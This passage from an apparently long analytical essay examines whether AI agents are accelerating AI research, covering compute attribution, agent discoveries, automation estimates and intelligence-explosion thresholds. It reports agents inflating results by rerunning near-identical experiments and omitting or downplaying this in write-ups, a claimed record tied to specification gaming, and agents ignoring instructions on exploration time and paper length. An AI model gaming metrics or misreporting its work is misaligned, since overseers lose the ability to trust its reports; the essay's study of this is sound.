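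The second step separates labour from experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labour has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the present increase in labour is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, which she finds surprisingly close.

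That agreement is less impressive than it looks. By the square-root rule, twelve times the labour should speed up methods about 3.5-fold if ideas are as easy to find as before. Cotra needs only a two- to threefold speed-up, so either ideas have become harder to find, the staff are overestimating how much AI helps, or both. We can't tell from these figures which explanation is right, or whether both are.

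### Did research compute do it?

Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has sped up but thinks METR gives AI too much credit. If AI makes researchers more productive, they will have more ideas to test, which gives the company a strong incentive to buy more compute for experiments. Tadepalli models progress as labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so with compute fixed, AI would have to make labour about 3.5 times as productive to double progress. If the company also doubles its research compute, labour productivity only has to double.

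In the second case, AI provides 55% of the joint effect and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) applies these shares to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the whole acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, with the other 20% unexplained. This is compatible with METR's confidence about training compute, because a company can run many more experiments without growing its main training runs any faster.

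The calculation assumes that extra compute always costs about the same. It may not, because a company short of chips has to take them from training or from customers. According to Barlark, Tadepalli finds that AI's share returns to 80% only if the price of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling, which seems extreme.

A bigger weakness is that Tadepalli calculates what Anthropic should have done rather than what it did. The company's total compute bill tripled from 2024 to 2025 and rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If research compute grew in proportion to the bill, it grew only slightly faster than before. After a year it would be about 25% above the old trend, which would speed up progress by about 11% under the formula. Tadepalli's explanation therefore holds only if research took a growing share of the bill, and Anthropic hasn't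 published enough to show whether it did.

Part of the dispute is about how much of the gain to credit to AI. If the extra experiments were worth running only because AI had written the code for them, one can credit AI with the whole gain or divide it between AI and the chips. Barlark thinks METR may have credited it all to AI. Either way, Anthropic's progress sped up while its research inputs grew a great deal, so the choice doesn't change what we can conclude about the supply of ideas.

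### Or did reasoning training arrive late?

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), which is that each company sped up once. The industry's best scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, almost entirely because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't.

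On this view, Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reasoning training as OpenAI, but a year later. Its acceleration would then come from a second company benefiting from a cheap 2024 discovery, and would not be evidence about newer ideas. METR's view that factors other than AI influenced the change in late 2025 fits this explanation well. So does a passage dprkay quotes from the assessment, in which an Anthropic researcher favours an explanation that the company redacted but labelled a "non-AI factor".

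Anthropic already had reasoning models in early 2025, so nostalgebraist has to assume that the company used reasoning training only on a small scale for most of that year. That is possible, since the gains depend heavily on how much compute goes into the training. METR saw internal data on reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current pace to AI, but Anthropic redacted the reasons.

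Later data should help decide between the two accounts. If the cause was a late start with reasoning training, the slope would change once and then stay constant. If better AI keeps speeding up research, the slope should keep getting steeper.

### What a dollar of research now buys

Whichever explanation is right, Anthropic's progress per dollar has fallen. If its reported bills were spread evenly within each period, the company spent about $4.3 billion a year on compute during METR's earlier period and about $21 billion a year during the later one. That is a fivefold increase in spending for 1.9 times the progress, so index points per dollar fell by about 60%. If progress from methods alone sped up 2.5 to 3 times, as in the examples above, that progress fell by 40% to 50% per dollar.

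Part of that decline only reflects compute growing faster than staff. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. The midpoints of METR's two periods are about fifteen months apart, so the number of researchers would have grown by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. With that growth and five times the compute, Tadepalli's formula predicts that methods would improve 2.8 to 3.4 times as fast, before counting any help from AI. This prediction is about equal to the actual increase, or slightly above it.

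The more AI has helped researchers, therefore, the harder new ideas must have become to find. If AI made each researcher only four times as productive, the low end of Cotra's range, the formula predicts a six- to sevenfold speed-up. Improvements in methods would have delivered between a third and a half of that. If customers took a growing share of the compute, so that research compute rose threefold instead of fivefold, the shortfall is smaller, but the formula still predicts a 4.7- to 5.7-fold speed-up.

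None of this shows that cheap discoveries in particular have become rarer. A threefold gain in methods could come from three high-impact discoveries of 1.5-fold each, or from a dozen of 1.1-fold each, which are too small to count as high-impact. Loss curves and capability scores would look the same in both cases, and they would also look the same whether an improvement took one experiment or a thousand.

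Interviews at Anthropic suggest that individual attempts may now cost less. One researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which ones work, and another said that ideas and compute are the only bottlenecks left, according to Barlark. Suppose a successful attempt used to take $500,000 of labour and $100,000 of compute, and AI cuts the labour by 90%. The same attempt now costs $150,000, and an idea that needed $2 million of labour and $500,000 of compute now costs $700,000, which puts it below the $1 million line. If only one in 200 of the $150,000 attempts now succeeds, the company spends $30 million per discovery. Cheap discoveries, not counting the cost of failed attempts, could therefore become more common even while the company made very few discoveries per dollar.

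## Can automated researchers find the remaining easy gains?

An AI agent can now test hundreds of small changes to a training program for about $100 of chip time. If many cheap, high-impact discoveries remain, agents ought to be finding some of them. So far they have made many real improvements to AI methods, but nearly all are small. Either the easy gains are mostly gone, or agents can't find the ones that are left.

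### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty compare an AI agent to a robot that helps people pick apples. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm. The robot works quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches, while a person can eventually reach every apple. In their model, λ is the share of the gains that the agent can reach, r is how fast each picker finds the remaining gains, and x is the amount spent on each (A for agent, H for human):

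gains left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 60% of the gains and has a search rate of 5, while the human has a search rate of 1.

| Units spent | Gains left by the agent alone | Gains left by the human alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 76% | 90% |
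| 0.36 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.69 | 42% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 41% | 41% |
| 2.00 | 40% | 14% |

The agent finds half the gains after 0.36 units of effort, while a human needs 0.69. But the agent alone can never find more than 60% of them, and the human overtakes it after about 0.9 units.

In this example, a second 0.36 units of agent effort finds only a sixth as much as the first. The cheapest plan is to use the agent until another dollar would find more if spent on a human, which happens here when half the gains are left, and then switch to humans. Compared with using humans throughout, this saves about 0.33 units, however long the humans continue. The saving is 15% of the cost of finding 90% of the gains, but only 7% of the cost of finding 99%.

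Most models of AI-assisted research predict a lasting acceleration, because AI either makes researchers more productive or replaces them. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents produces one jump, and progress then returns to the human pace. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who described AI's work on Paul Erdős's open problems in much the same way. He said AI had helped solve about fifty of the easiest problems and about six hundred remained, and he thought the next big advance in models might lead to a few more solutions.

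Even if the model is right, total progress may look smooth because companies often release new AI models, human discoveries give agents new things to improve, and people also use AI in their own research.

Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of how much an agent could improve an already well-optimised algorithm in March 2026. In their introduction, they put the gain at about a week of expert work. Later, in what they call a very loose reading of the evidence, they put it at about a month. For a researcher paid $1 million a year, a week's work costs roughly $19,000 and a month's roughly $83,000. A company can't multiply the gain by running the agent repeatedly on one problem, but it can run the agent on many problems. A week's worth of progress on each of 100 algorithms would equal nearly two years of one expert's work.

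In another version of the model, the robot grows taller as it picks apples, just as better AI methods produce better agents. Its growth depends on how much height each apple adds and how densely apples hang just above its reach. If each extra centimetre of height leads to another 0.8 centimetres, an initial gain of 1 centimetre leads to a total of 5 before growth stops. If each leads to more than 1 centimetre, growth sustains itself. So for self-improvement, the number of gains just beyond the agents' reach matters more than the total number remaining.

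### What agents have found

The table below lists the best-known finds, with figures from Cunningham and Shetty and from METR's August 2026 survey of discovery rates, *How much has discovery accelerated?* A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip.

| System | What it improved | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | A kernel used to train Google's Gemini models | 23% faster |
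| TTT-Discover (January 2026) | A kernel used in AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | More than 15% better than the best human versions |
| autoresearch (March 2026) | Time to train nanochat to GPT-2's level | About 11% |
| Hiverge | nanoGPT speedrun | About 1.2% |
| Locus | nanoGPT speedrun | About 0.9% |
| Hiverge | CIFAR-10 speedrun | 23% less time |

A large speed-up in one kernel may save little total training time. AlphaEvolve's 23% kernel speed-up cut Gemini's total training time by only 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of it. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for scheduling jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute. Both gains are valuable at Google's scale, since 1% of a $500 million training budget is $5 million, but they are much smaller than the 1.5-fold gain of a high-impact discovery.

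Autoresearch is the clearest example of what cheap trial and error can do. In this project, Andrej Karpathy had an agent modify a small language model and test each change by training for about five minutes on a single H100 chip. Over two days, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, each giving an improvement of about half a percent.

Karpathy said the adjustments were real and that he hadn't found them himself, but he didn't consider them novel research yet. They included new constants for AdamW and changes to the random seed, which sets the model's random starting point. The seed changes are unlikely to help anyone else. Four independent sets of adjustments with this much benefit would multiply to a 1.5-fold gain. But if the apple-picking model is right, the same agent would find much less in a second search of the same program.

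The AI-set speedrun records are also modest. Hiverge's system replaced slow Python loops with faster library calls, and Locus's combined two operations so that the chip wrote less to memory. Cunningham and Shetty call these changes shallow compared with Muon, which cut the time by 21%. The description is fair, but human contestants have also made many shallow changes, and their recent records have cut the time by only about 1.4% on average, so the AI records look ordinary for the contest.

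The CIFAR-10 speedrun is a contest to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy on one chip. Hiverge cut the record from 2.59 seconds to about 2 seconds, a 1.3-fold speed-up, though according to the survey, gains of this size are not exceptional in the contest's history. Someone later claimed 1.83 seconds with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but the contest hasn't acknowledged that record. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test of this model and two others on the same task. The survey cites specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose, as a reason for caution about the claimed record.

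TTT-Discover keeps training a model while the model works on a problem. Its developers reported new records on all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial computing cost. The engineers who set the AlphaFold task accepted the result as legitimate and thought the strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed.

Benchmarks of agents show a similar pattern. Cunningham and Shetty cite one in which an agent made a graph calculation 142 times faster by replacing ordinary Python with calls to a fast mathematical library. The gain was so large mostly because the original program was slow. The same agent will find more to improve in code nobody has optimised than in code that holds a speedrun record.

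Small budgets are enough for a lot of this work. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on the optimizer speedrun, each using eight H200 chips for up to eight days. At $2 per chip-hour, the longest run would cost about $3,100, and all 153 would cost less than $480,000, not counting the cost of the models. By May, AI agents had beaten the best human entry in the speedrun by 2%. Prime Intellect isn't confident that methods from such a speedrun will scale or that anyone would use them to train real models.

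### Is the overall pace of discovery rising?

Announcements of AI discoveries are a biased sample, because people rarely announce that an agent found nothing. *How much has discovery accelerated?* avoids some of this problem by using complete histories of records, whoever set them. It finds no clear acceleration in any of its seven series on algorithms.

| Series | Recent progress, as of August 2026 | Finds credited to AI |
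|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT speedrun | Regular since September 2025 | Five, a small share of the total |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | New record 23% faster | The latest record |
| Hutter Prize, for compressing Wikipedia text | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver | 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in successive years to 2025 | None |
| MIPLIB, a library of hard optimization problems | Active, but below the peaks of 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
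| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013 | One 0.6% speed improvement |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | A fall of 0.0024 since 2010 | None |

In software security, by contrast, the developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. They marked 15 of the 36 as AI-related. Of those 15, 12 were rated low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21, so AI seems to have made mostly easier finds there too.

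One explanation for the difference is money. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, whereas few people have a reason to spend heavily on compressing Wikipedia. AI may also be better at some kinds of problem than others, or companies may keep their best algorithms secret. The survey can't establish which explanation matters most, and it describes the limited effect of results like TTT-Discover's as somewhat puzzling.

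I wouldn't draw strong conclusions from the flat series. Only two of the seven involve training neural networks, and Gurobi reports its gains once a year, so its data was missing most of 2026. But the survey is good evidence that agents had not set off a rush of public discoveries by last summer.

### Can agents invent a method?

Speedruns give agents a clear score and quick feedback, but inventing a training method requires them to choose an approach, build it and work out whether it helps. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether agents could match a recent human discovery they hadn't seen.

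The human discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to improve on a strong existing method, with 3,000 chip-hours each and no internet access. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $6,000 of computing per agent, far below the $1 million limit for a cheap discovery.

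On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's improvement. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training. Even this gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had access to. Epoch AI put Fable 5's method at 2% of SDPO's improvement, and Owen and Bye say it failed to improve performance.

Both agents made their results look better than they were by rerunning nearly identical experiments. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average even when the change being tested is useless. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

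Human checking makes agent discoveries more expensive than they seem. A researcher paid $1 million a year costs about $4,000 per working day, so two days of checking would cost more than the agent's computing. If an agent produces dozens of false discoveries for each real one, people could spend most of the budget rejecting the false ones.

Owen and Bye also report results for two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of SDPO, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. An agent can therefore miss a gain even when it already has the idea, because it can't make it work.

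One test with one target method is limited evidence. Fable 5's result is also harder to interpret because Anthropic limits how much the model helps with developing leading language models. The examples in Anthropic's description, which METR's survey quotes, concern pretraining, computing infrastructure and chip design but not post-training, so the restrictions may not have affected this test. Still, companies' internal agents could be better researchers than the ones outsiders can try.

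Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on more open-ended research in July 2026. They gave the agents two questions from unpublished work and asked the researchers who did that work to judge the agents' papers. The agents did the engineering, but the researchers rejected both papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) says the test came from CRUX, a Princeton project whose members recorded their predictions before the runs.

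*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious goals on the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same unpromising direction. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports similar weaknesses in a much larger experiment, in which 936 agents wrote studies and reviewed each other's work for twelve weeks. Thirty-five human laboratories supplied the hardware, budgets and topics. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly fixed errors in their own work before publishing it, which is better behaviour than Epoch AI saw. Most of the agents'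 experiments used models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they were very unlikely to find ideas that work only in much larger models.

Judgement seems to be the common difficulty. In one task from METR's latest capability tests, models designed new tests of AI (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and no program can quickly check whether a research direction was worth choosing.

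Agents' prospects therefore differ across parts of AI development. Cunningham and Shetty expect them to do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where tests are quick and cheap. They expect less in pretraining, where researchers may learn whether an idea works only after a large and expensive run. If so, agents may struggle to find another advance like the Transformer, although the Transformer showed a clear advantage in very small models.

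### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Companies can benefit from agents that aren't fully independent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built what it calls an automated research intern. The system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

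By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organization. If agent days were as useful as human ones, total labour would be 4.1 times the human amount. Tadepalli's formula for research progress, used earlier for Anthropic, would then imply that methods improve 2.2 times as fast with compute fixed. But agent days are probably less useful, especially if people have to supply the difficult ideas.

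More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a human to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output, and people still chose the research priorities. Anthropic has described its own agents as more independent. It says humans now make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. The two companies may be counting quite different decisions.

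Agents are also expensive at this level of use. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. At $7,000 a day, one researcher's agents would cost $1 million in 143 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than these prices, but AI for researchers who use agents this heavily could cost as much as their salaries.

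OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. The company notes that its compute had also grown. It doesn't say how many of these experiments led to discoveries, so its figures don't show whether good ideas have become easier to find.

Automated research has produced some useful improvements. The METR survey quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a speculator, a small model that guesses a larger model's next tokens. The resulting improvements made the larger model generate text more than 15% more efficiently. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic reported no strong diminishing returns so far.

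### The exponent that stopped at 9/4

One of METR's seven series, the matrix-multiplication exponent, has changed a lot since August. The exponent describes how the number of operations needed to multiply two matrices grows with their size. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ operations, so the exponent is 3. Mathematicians had lowered it to 2.8074 by 1969 and 2.3755 by 1990. The six improvements after 2010 lowered it only from 2.3737 to 2.3713.

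In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that a matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible, and outside researchers have since proved it again. In November it published an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The November paper also formalizes the exponent in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The drop from 2.3713 to 2.25 was about 50 times as large as the previous six improvements combined.

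The result is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as matrices become extremely large. It doesn't by itself make AI training cheaper. If the new method takes K × n^2.25 operations, where K is a constant, it needs fewer operations than the ordinary n³ method only when n^0.75 is larger than K. For a matrix with 10,000 rows and columns, n^0.75 is 1,000, so if K is a million, the new method takes a thousand times as many operations as the ordinary one. Earlier methods with low exponents had constants far too large for practical use.

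The result matters more as a warning that a flat trend doesn't mean little improvement is left. In August, there was still a large improvement that neither people nor earlier AI systems had managed to find, though a reasonable observer could have concluded otherwise because the exponent had barely moved for more than three decades. The result also doesn't fit the apple-picking model very well, since the model assumes that people can reach every apple and that only the agents' reach is limited.

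The November proof rules out any further reduction in the exponent. Nobody has a similar proof for AI training methods.

### What would a poor harvest show?

Suppose an agent works on an algorithm for a week, finds a 1% improvement and then gets stuck. Its results would look the same whether 1% was all that was left to find or 50% was left and the agent missed the rest.

Epoch AI's experiment helps separate these explanations because its designers knew a larger gain existed. People had already discovered SDPO, and the agents missed at least 85% of its benefit. The agents lacked the necessary ability, so we can learn very little from their failure about whether AI research is running out of ideas.

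The speedrun gives weaker evidence in the same direction. By early April 2026, AI systems had contributed to four records. The record time fell another 7% by early June, but METR's survey listed only one more AI contribution by August. People apparently kept finding gains that agents had not found. This evidence would be more convincing if we knew that someone had run good agents on every new record and that no contestant had used AI without saying so.

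A better test would give each new generation of agents the same starting program and budget. If gains remained, stronger agents should find more of them, but if the program was nearly optimal, every generation would find almost nothing. The main difficulty is that newer models' training data may include later improvements to the program, as happened with SDPO.

If agents find many easy gains, the result could also be misleading, because human researchers would look less productive. In the earlier example, the first unit of human effort finds 63% of all the gains if nobody has searched before, but only 25% if an agent has already found every gain it can. Human discoveries per dollar would fall by 60%, even though no idea had become harder to find.

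Present evidence suggests that agents have made few large discoveries mostly because of their own limits, rather than a shortage of discoveries to make. A method like SDPO could have been found with a few thousand dollars of computing, but two of the strongest public models of the time didn't find it. By contrast, agents can find many small adjustments to a well-defined program in days, which leaves much less for the next search to find.

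## What does each answer imply for continuous progress?

If agents miss gains that exist, better agents may find them later, perhaps many at once. How suddenly AI could progress depends partly on how many cheap ideas remain and partly on whether finding some makes others easier to find.

### If cheap discoveries are running out

The fewer overlooked ideas there are, the smaller the jump they could cause. In the earlier example of a fixed pool, about 18 of the 20 cheap ideas remain after the first year. If each has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5, finding all 18 at once would improve efficiency about 1,500-fold. After the fourth year, an average of 1.3 remain, and finding them all would improve efficiency about 1.7-fold. Nobody is likely to find 18 ideas at once, but competition for them steadily reduces the largest possible jump.

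If cheap, high-impact discoveries are becoming rarer, progress would come mostly from expensive ideas and larger training runs. That progress can be uneven too. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and a company trains a leading model only every second year, each of its models uses 25 times as much compute as the one before. The delay that gw suspects at OpenAI would have caused such a jump. Outsiders should find these jumps easier to anticipate than jumps from cheap discoveries, because large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide.

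### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Steven Byrnes draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a shortage of ideas. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he contrasts two views of machine learning. The first is that people who try something new soon get close to the most efficient way of doing it with their data and hardware. The second is that there are a huge number of possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. He thinks the history of language models fits the first view better, because he credits changes to the core learning method since the Transformer with less than a tenfold gain.

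Suppose a new kind of AI starts out a thousand times less efficient than it could be. If researchers improve it threefold a year, closing the gap takes more than six years, and people see many weak versions first. If researchers close most of the gap almost as soon as the method works, there may be no weak versions to serve as a warning.

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a new kind of AI that uses a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex, which nobody understands yet. He guesses that training it to human level would take roughly one gaming graphics chip. Once such a system was clearly on the way to general intelligence, he thinks another 0 to 30 person-years of research would make it superintelligent, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years for the same step. Byrnes expects this step to take at most two years and doesn't rule out that it could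 happen within a single training run. It wouldn't require AI to improve itself.

In Christiano's gradual scenario, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive in a world that looks much like today's.

The efficient-market argument is that someone would probably have found such a valuable algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that sudden, very profitable breakthroughs are rare, but he points to wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as ideas that could have come much earlier. He expects language models to matter no more in finding the new algorithm than ordinary research tools such as PyTorch. If language-model agents find it instead, its arrival could be part of an acceleration already under way.

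Another objection is that AI can make up for its weaknesses with speed, size and many copies, so it should become powerful gradually. Byrnes replies that slow progress requires some ingredient that stays hard to improve for years, and he can't see what it would be. Compute seems a reasonable candidate. His reply relies heavily on the guess about one gaming chip. If each serious experiment needed a large cluster, the last stage of research could take much longer.

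His evidence from language models is also thin, as he acknowledges. The tenfold figure leaves out reasoning training, and including it would raise the figure to about a hundredfold by the earlier estimate. Still, he has identified a real gap in the case for continuity. A shortage of ways to improve the Transformer makes one kind of jump less likely, but it is weak evidence about whether somebody will replace the Transformer with something far better.

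### If cheap discoveries keep coming

Many small discoveries produce smoother progress than a few large ones. The table assumes that methods improve threefold a year on average and that discoveries arrive at random. The last column gives the standard deviation of a year's logarithmic progress as a percentage of its average.

| Gain per discovery | Discoveries per year | Chance of a year with none | Variation from year to year |
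|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02-fold | 55 | almost zero | 13% |
| 1.2-fold | 6.0 | 0.2% | 41% |
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 | 7% | 61% |
| 10-fold | 0.5 | 62% | 145% |

Growth in training compute makes progress even smoother. If compute grows fivefold a year while methods improve threefold, the combined gain is 15-fold a year. At that rate, a discovery that gives a 1.5-fold gain equals less than two months of progress, and one that gives a tenfold gain equals about ten months. Even the Transformer's estimated 91-fold gain over the LSTM at 10¹⁸ FLOP would equal only about 20 months.

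A single discovery could still cause a sudden jump in progress if it were worth several years of progress, worked immediately at full scale, and had no weaker version already in use. How often this happens depends on how common exceptional ideas are. In the earlier record model, an idea that beats the previous best tenfold turns up about once in 300 years with a Pareto exponent of 2.5, and about once in nine years with an exponent of 1. Amodei's remark that companies occasionally find tenfold gains suggests that very large gains are less rare than an exponent of 2.5 implies.

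A discovery can also look far more sudden on one test than it does overall. OpenAI's o1 scored far above GPT-4o on a mathematics exam, although Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from reasoning models was only about tenfold. Companies can create jumps by saving up improvements. If a company makes five discoveries months apart, each giving a 1.5-fold gain, and first uses them together in its next large model, the combined gain is 7.6-fold.

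### A one-time harvest

Suppose people have missed ten gains of 1.2-fold each. Together, these gains would improve efficiency 6.2-fold, which is about 1.7 years of progress at threefold a year. If agents found all ten in three months, efficiency would improve about eightfold in that quarter instead of the usual 1.3-fold. Once the agents ran out of ideas they could find, progress would return to threefold a year, or slower if people would soon have found the same ideas themselves.

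*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. One possible cause is a low limit on improvement. A program can't use more than 100% of a chip's capacity, so if it already uses 50%, better code can at most double its speed. Byrnes makes the same point about engineering in general. He guesses that optimization could speed up a careless early version of a training program 20-fold, but a version that people had already worked on for months perhaps only threefold.

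A growth spurt can also end because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the compute, and agents cut the compute for one of them to a tenth. Total compute falls to 55% of what it was, a 1.8-fold gain. Even if that step needed no compute at all, the gain would be only twofold.

A self-sustaining acceleration is different because each improvement helps produce the next. Under Cunningham and colleagues' definition, it continues even if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed. The ten missed gains could start such an acceleration only if the better AI they produced found enough new gains.

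For progress to become a true runaway, each round of improvement also has to take less time than the last, according to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If every round takes six months, growing improvements can make progress very fast but never infinite. If the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into one year. In reality, the time needed to train a model would interrupt the series long before progress became infinite.

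### What r measures

Most models of a software intelligence explosion depend on a number called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Both rates are logarithmic, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research inputs double once.

The threshold is 1 once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, because doubling efficiency then doubles the research those chips can do. If r is above 1, doubling the research more than doubles efficiency, which is more than enough to double the research again. If r is below 1, efficiency less than doubles, which is too little to double the research again, and progress slows.

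Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives this from a standard economic formula:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is efficiency, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. With fully automated research on fixed chips, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises with A only if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β is r.

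A value of r just above 1 would produce a fairly gentle acceleration. Suppose there is no duplication (λ = 1) and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. After ten doublings, when efficiency is about a thousand times higher, the next doubling takes 25 months if r is 0.83, about four months if r is 1.07, and a week if r is 1.89.

### Is r above 1?

All three values come from published estimates. The lowest is Epoch AI's figure for computer chess, where the data are unusually good because the developers of the chess program Stockfish measure the gain from each improvement. Epoch AI used the number of tests they ran as the research input and found an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is still possible.

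Epoch AI also studied computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. The central estimate was above 1 in all four fields, but not by enough to rule out a value below 1. For each field it had only an average rate of improvement and a count of people who had published relevant papers, so it gives more weight to chess. The vision and reinforcement-learning figures also measure how efficiently systems learn, not how efficiently they run, so 1 isn't the exact threshold for them.

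These values are much higher than those for the whole US economy, where Bloom and his co-authors found 0.32 and Epoch AI calculated 0.25. Even so, Epoch AI doesn't consider its results strong evidence that software improvements alone could cause explosive progress. Software has historically improved alongside hardware, and faster chips may have made many of the software gains possible.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the newest estimate of r, 1.07. The efficiency of running AI models has improved about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate, 0.92, by that of the second, 0.86, gives the estimate.

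Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill produced two, and Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden produced one. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a range without a central value.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
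| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4 |

Four of the five central estimates are above 1, but only Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is entirely above 1. Eth and Davidson's range starts at 1.

In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires both enough efficiency progress and AI that takes over new kinds of research task quickly enough. The second condition matters because many beginners can't always replace one excellent researcher. Tadepalli puts the return for this condition at 3.45, above its threshold of 1. In 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time. Tadepalli cautions against treating this figure as the probability of an explosion, because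 the data are too uncertain. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing everything else in the model.

The supply of cheap ideas matters because some past efficiency gains can't be repeated. Tadepalli mentions the Chinchilla correction and the removal of duplicated text from training data. If a quarter of past logarithmic progress came from easy gains that are now gone, and nothing replaced them, an r of 1.07 would fall to 0.80. It would not fall this way if the field still had plenty of cheap ideas.

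Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research about 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a ten-point gain would make research 2.4 times as productive, short of the required increase of about fourfold. They conclude that AI progress is probably not self-sustaining yet, but the gain per point has been rising.

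### Gains that depend on larger training runs

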